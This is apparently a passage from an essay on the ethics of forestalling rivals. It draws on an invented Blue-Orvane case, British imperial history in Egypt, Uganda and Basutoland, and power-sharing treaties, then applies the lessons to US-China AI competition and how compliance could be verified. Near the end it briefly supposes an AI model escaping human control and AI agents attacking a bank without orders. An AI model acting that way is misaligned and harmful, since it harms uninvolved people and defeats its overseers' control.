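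Glover looked at the side effects of refusing in cases like George's, and wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". For example, if Blue left Orvane alone, a deputy in Red who opposed the invasion could point to Blue's restraint. The benefit is modest, and it would come too late if Red's regiments were already marching.

Glover also worried that if everyone accepted the argument, people would use it to excuse all sorts of terrible behaviour. According to course notes from Pomona College (2021), he discussed the strange solution of letting only a few people know that the argument was sound. A parliamentary government could hardly do this. Ferry needed votes for his expedition, so he had to make his case in the Chamber, and Germans and Italians could read it the next day.

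### The lesser evil

Blue's ministers might admit that annexation wrongs Orvane and defend it as the lesser evil. Many legal systems allow a similar defence. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin to survive. But he must be in real danger and have no other shelter, and he may not burn the owner's furniture if there is firewood. He must leave when the storm ends and should pay for the damage.

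Philosophers who accept this defence usually think that the harm prevented has to be much greater than the harm done, because the victim has a right not to suffer it. The earlier test was that Blue should take Orvane only if *p* × *R* > *O*, where *p* is the chance that Red comes, *R* is the harm under Red and *O* is the harm under Blue. Suppose instead that the harm prevented must be at least twice the harm done:

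*p* × *R* > 2 × *O*.

With *R* at 10 and *O* at 6, Blue is not allowed to annex Orvane even if Red is certain to come, because 10 is less than twice 6. If Blue ruled so mildly that *O* was only 2, it would be allowed to annex Orvane when Red's chance of coming was above 40%. Nobody can show that the right factor is two rather than one and a half or five.

A factor may also be unnecessary when the people harmed would themselves otherwise suffer more. A surgeon may amputate a leg to save a patient's life without showing that the benefit is some multiple of the harm, but the surgeon asks the patient first. If the people of Orvane agreed to Blue's rule, the original test would be enough. The comparison with surgery fails completely when somebody else gets the benefit, as in the British company's pamphlet, which argued for ruling Ugandans to protect Egypt's water.

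### If every frightened power may do the same

A preventive war is an attack on a country because it may become dangerous later, while a pre-emptive war is an attack on an enemy that is about to strike. The United Nations Charter allows force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", a rule that McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, says may have seemed reasonable in the past. War is usually disastrous, so it was sensible to try diplomacy until the last moment, and a country could often defend itself after the enemy had struck. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive think a country that waited would have no chance to defend itself.

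Michael Walzer was more permissive in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He allowed a state to strike first if another state clearly intended to harm it and was actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. He did not allow a war merely because a neighbour was growing stronger. The balance of power is always changing, so a rule that permitted such wars would permit them all the time.

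The philosopher David Luban developed the objection in a 2004 article, whose central sections appeared in Russian as Luban (2016). He asks what would happen if every state followed the same rule. If Blue may attack Red because it fears what Red will do one day, then Red has an excellent reason to fear Blue. By the same rule, Red may attack first, so both states become legitimate targets.

Luban would allow preventive war only against a few states with a violent ideology, a record of acting on it, and growing means to do so. He excluded two grounds for war: threats to an economic interest in higher living standards, and dangers that don't come from the target's deliberate actions. By this standard, the fear that Chinese companies will win customers does not justify anything more harmful than competing with them. A missile strike on a Chinese data centre would be a preventive war in the ordinary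 sense and would have to meet Luban's full test.

Dipert (2021), by contrast, argues in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* that traditional just war thinking may not forbid preventive war absolutely, and he doubts that such a war is clearly illegal in every case. He compares it to nuclear deterrence and humanitarian intervention, which are also hard cases for the tradition. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that no threat could ever be bad enough to justify preventive war. It doesn't help much with Orvane, because a preventive war at least targets the country that poses the threat and Orvane threatens nobody.

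A rule that permits forestalling can also do great harm even when many of the annexations are justified, because governments sometimes misjudge whether a rival is coming. Suppose there are 100 small harbours like Orvane's, and a rival is coming to 30 of them. If governments judge each case correctly 80% of the time, they will annex 24 of the 30 threatened harbours and 14 of the 70 unthreatened ones. If annexation spares people 4 units of harm when the rival is coming and costs them 6 when it is not, the rule prevents 96 units and causes 84, which is barely worthwhile. If ministers who want harbours see a rival in half of the unthreatened cases instead of a fifth, the rule causes 210 units of harm while still preventing only 96.

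### Gladstone on Egypt

In August 1877 Gladstone, then in opposition, wrote an essay against taking Egypt. Russia was at war with the Ottoman Empire, which nominally ruled Egypt, and those who wanted to take it said Britain would need it if Russia gained control of the Bosphorus. Gladstone called every scheme for acquiring power in Egypt "a new snare laid in the path of our policy" (Wang, *Parliament and Empire*).

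He thought that taking any Egyptian land would lead to taking more. "We cannot enjoy the luxury of taking Egyptian soil by pinches," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in the Evening Post's *Britain's Policy in Egypt* (1917). He predicted that a first foothold would be "the almost certain egg of a North African Empire", which would grow until it reached the lakes at the source of the White Nile and joined Natal and Cape Town. Britain declared its protectorate over Uganda 17 years later.

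The Manchester Examiner's *Mr. Gladstone on Aggression on Egypt* added that Britain's fleet could keep the Suez Canal open as long as it was stronger than its rivals' fleets. If Britain lost that strength, owning Egypt would not save it. Annexation would also turn France and Italy into enemies, just when Britain might need one of them as an ally. On this view, taking Egypt was unnecessary and would probably make Britain less safe.

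The Spectator's *Mr. Gladstone and Egypt* admitted that Britain got along very well without Egypt, but thought it indispensable that no other first-class European power should have it, and was sure that Gladstone agreed. It described Egyptian peasants as paying ruinous taxes to a government that treated them like slaves. If only the British fleet stopped France or Italy from rescuing them, it argued, Britain had a duty either to rule Egypt itself or to let another civilised government do it.

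This is a good question to ask a power that keeps others out purely for its own benefit. But *The Spectator* assumed that only conquest could help the Egyptians, and its own account suggests another way. Much of the tax went to European creditors, who were getting seven per cent, and their governments could have pressed them to accept less. *The Spectator* also expected the Egyptians to approve of being conquered "probably after ten years", so by its own estimate they would be ruled without their consent until then.

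The article suggested that Britain could calm the French by supporting their claim to Syria or Tunis. In 1878, when Britain took over the administration of Cyprus, Salisbury told the French foreign minister that Britain would not object if France took Tunis, which it did in 1881. Britain had helped clear the way because it wanted something for itself. One annexation can license another in this way even when everyone understands the precedent.

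Before Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, Prime Minister Gladstone looked for alternatives. Wang describes how Gladstone tried to get the European powers to act together, and how his foreign secretary preferred to use Turkish troops if force became necessary. According to the Waikato Times' *Turkish Occupation of Egypt*, Gladstone later said that on the day before the British navy bombarded Alexandria, he had urged Turkey to occupy the country, but the Sultan refused. *The Emancipation of Egypt*, a later tract, argued that neutralisation, which would have kept out every power including Britain, was the only solution for Europe, Britain and Africa.

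After the British victory that September, Gladstone hoped to start withdrawing in "a week or two". In 1883 he told a friend that it would be hard for him to retract his 1877 article. By 1917 the *Evening Post* considered the temporary occupation indistinguishable from a permanent one. The last British troops did not leave their bases until 1956, and British forces returned briefly that autumn in the Suez invasion.

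### Hobson's answer

In *Imperialism, A Study* (1902), the best-known English attack on imperialism, the economist and journalist John A. Hobson made a large concession to his opponents. In a chapter on what he called "the lower races", he argued that if governments stayed away, "private adventurers" would come instead. These slavers, treasure hunters and traders in guns and spirits would do more harm than officials, because nobody would control them. He gave the Congo Free State and the chartered companies as examples.

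This is also a forestalling argument, with businessmen as the rival. Hobson considered the reply that local people could defend themselves if adventurers could not call on their own governments for help. He thought the reply had some merit, but he doubted that local people could resist traders who used trickery rather than force. He may have rejected this alternative too quickly. The police of Rhodes's company, for example, would have been much weaker without support from London.

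Hobson would allow one country to govern another only if three conditions held. The governing country had to serve the good of the world rather than its own interests. The people it governed had to benefit. And someone other than the governing country had to judge whether it met those two conditions. He thought real empires always failed the last condition.

He therefore dismissed the claim that colonies "would have fared worse if left either to themselves or to another European Power" as the "untested and unverified ipse dixit of an interested party", meaning it rested only on the word of someone with a stake in the matter. He called governments trustees who answered to no court. He also noted that the powers never chose a ruler for its competence. If they had wanted to bring Western ideas to China, they might have asked Japan to help, but each thought of its own trade instead.

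Hobson's conditions leave out consent. He compared whole peoples to children and thought governments could sometimes force an education on them. An international council that shared this view could hand a country to a foreign ruler whom its people hated. Hobson saw some of the danger, and worried that the powers would form a self-chosen oligarchy and live off everyone else's labour.

### What would justify it?

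By these arguments, Blue would have to show that the danger to Orvane is real and that nothing less drastic would meet it, such as arming the kingdom, guaranteeing its borders or making a treaty with Red. The harm Blue prevents must clearly exceed the harm it does. The people of Orvane must agree, knowing what they are agreeing to and free to refuse. Blue's powers must be no wider than the danger requires and must end when the danger does. Since Blue has an interest in whether these conditions are judged to be met, someone else should have a say in that judgment.

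Basutoland, now Lesotho, came closer to meeting these conditions than most colonies. In the 1860s its king, Moshoeshoe, was losing a war against the Boers of the Orange Free State, who were taking his people's best farmland. He had repeatedly asked for British protection, and Britain annexed the country in 1868. Even so, Britain let the Boers keep much of the land they had conquered. It then handed the country to the Cape Colony, which provoked a revolt by trying to disarm the Basotho. Britain had to take the country back in 1884.

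Hobson admired how the British then ruled Basutoland. Chiefs governed through their own institutions, Europeans could not own land, and prospectors had to stay out. He contrasted this with Rhodesia, where colonists treated Africans as "live tools". But the British stayed until 1966, long after the Orange Free State had lost its independence. By then they could say that the danger came from South Africa, which had wanted to absorb the territory since 1910 and which most Basotho had good reason to fear. So even in a favourable case, it is hard to say when the danger has ended.

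### Three promises to stay out

Taking Orvane is necessary only if Red would not agree to leave it alone. The imperial powers sometimes made such agreements, with mixed results.

In a declaration of 10 March 1862, Britain and France promised each other to respect the independence of the sultans of Zanzibar and Muscat. Neither sultan was a party to it. The declaration worked while Europeans had little interest in East Africa. Germany had made no such promise when Peters began collecting treaties. It joined the declaration in 1886, through the same agreement with Britain that reduced the sultan of Zanzibar's mainland possessions to a narrow coastal strip. Four years later Britain made Zanzibar a protectorate. France objected that this broke the declaration, and Britain obtained its consent by recognising French claims in Madagascar and the Sahara.

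The promise to Zanzibar therefore lasted 28 years and gave France something to bargain with, but it didn't help the sultan because he had no right to enforce it. The promise lasted longer in Muscat, where Britain never declared a protectorate. Britain still dominated the country in practice, and in 1899 it threatened to bombard the sultan's palace to make him cancel a French coaling station.

In January 1896, Britain and France declared that neither would send troops into central Siam, around the Menam river and Bangkok, without the other's consent, or seek privileges there that the other did not share. Siam did not sign the declaration, which left out the country's eastern and southern edges. Salisbury denied that this put Siam's rights there in doubt, but France and Britain had taken several of those provinces by 1909.

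Britain and France kept their word in central Siam until the Second World War, when Japan invaded. Japan had no part in their declaration, but in June 1940 it had signed its own treaty promising to respect Siam's territory, and it broke that treaty 18 months later. The Anglo-French promise covered the part of the country where keeping it suited both sides. Each wanted a gap between their colonies, and each could easily have noticed if the other's troops had marched on Bangkok. Siam also had a working government, which gave them little excuse to intervene.

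In the more ambitious Anglo-Russian Convention of August 1907, Britain and Russia divided Persia into a Russian zone in the north, a British zone in the south-east and a neutral zone between them, and promised to respect Persian independence. They did not consult the Persians, who had won their first parliament the year before. The part about Afghanistan was supposed to take effect only when the amir agreed. He never did, but the two powers treated it as binding anyway.

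The convention ended most of the quarrelling between Britain and Russia, partly because Japan had just defeated Russia and partly because Britain and Russia both feared Germany, but it did much less for Persia. In 1911 Russia sent in troops and demanded that Persia dismiss its American treasurer, Morgan Shuster, who was trying to fix its finances. Britain, which needed Russia's support in Europe, did not stop it, and the Persian parliament closed. In 1915 the two allies secretly agreed that the neutral zone would go to Britain. The Bolsheviks renounced the convention in early 1918, a little over ten years after it was signed.

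So treaties could prevent a war between rivals and sometimes keep both out of a country. Hobson was right to call many of them business "deals". They lasted while they suited the powers that made them, and the people in the territory usually could not enforce the terms. For Orvane, a treaty with Red would be much more valuable if the kingdom also signed it and kept its own army.

### What could the United States and China agree on?

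Building AI at home is easier to justify than annexing a country, because a company that trains a model in Texas has not taken anyone's land. But if the model could escape human control, the company is also putting people in Jakarta and Nairobi at risk without their consent. Someone who defends racing therefore has to justify that risk as a lesser evil, by showing that no agreement would work, that the race prevents much more harm than it risks, and that the winner's advantage will not become permanent.

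Amodei's proposal for a deliberate slowdown meets some of these tests. He wants to give up part of the lead to work on safety and to invite outside evaluators into the companies, which would partly answer Hobson's complaint about trustees who judge themselves. An "eternal 1991" would fail the last test, because a power that meant to keep its advantage for ever would have no date for giving it up.

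The American and Chinese governments have taken small first steps. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. A hotline does not limit what anyone may build, but it could stop an accident from turning into a war. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese bank without orders, Beijing would need to hear quickly that Washington had not sent them.

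A hotline can also lead to a larger agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. That August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Each side could detect most of the banned explosions from outside the other's territory, so neither had to trust the other very much.

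### Can anyone check?

Outsiders can count some of the hardware that AI depends on. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips draws well over 100 megawatts, which makes it hard to hide from satellites or from anyone monitoring the electricity grid. Only a few companies can make the best chips, so governments could keep a register of where the chips go. They could also check, at least roughly, whether others were keeping to an agreement that limited the size of data centres or required inspections.

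It is much harder to check what the chips are doing. The same building can train a dangerous model, serve a harmless one or forecast the weather. Engineers have proposed chips that would keep a record of their work for inspectors, but each government would worry that the other had falsified the record or that the inspectors would steal its secrets. Smugglers already move restricted chips into China. Once a model has been trained, someone can carry away a copy on a few disks.

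Any limit would also go out of date. Suppose governments agree to inspect every project that uses more than 100,000 chips, because that is how many it takes to build something dangerous. If better methods halve the number needed each year, 12,500 chips will be enough after three years, and a dangerous project could escape inspection by staying under the limit. The agreement would need a way to lower its threshold quickly, without a new treaty each time.

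Sceptics can point to worse failures than Zanzibar. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and then built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it only in 1992. Agreements can also come too late. The Americans and Soviets began talks on limiting nuclear missiles in 1969. By the time they signed their first agreement in 1972, the United States was already fitting several warheads to a single missile, which the agreement did not cover. The Soviet Union soon did the same. AI is changing faster than missiles did, so a three-year negotiation could easily end with rules for models that nobody used any more.

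These are good reasons to distrust an agreement that lacks inspections or takes years to negotiate, but weaker reasons for refusing to try. The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet medium-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles within four years. The treaty worked for most of three decades before the United States left it in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

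The danger of cheating depends on how far the cheater could get before anyone noticed. If the United States is six months ahead and inspectors would discover a secret Chinese project within three months, a violation would use up about half the American lead. The United States could then start building again and would probably still be ahead. It can therefore accept imperfect inspections for a short slowdown. A ten-year halt would require much better inspections, because a hidden project would have time to overtake everyone.

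Beijing has a different problem, since an equal slowdown would keep it behind. Japan was in a similar position in 1922, when it accepted a treaty that allowed it three battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio from the start. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and two years later the limits ended. China might also leave an agreement that preserved the American lead in AI unless it got something in return, such as access to chips, subject to inspection.
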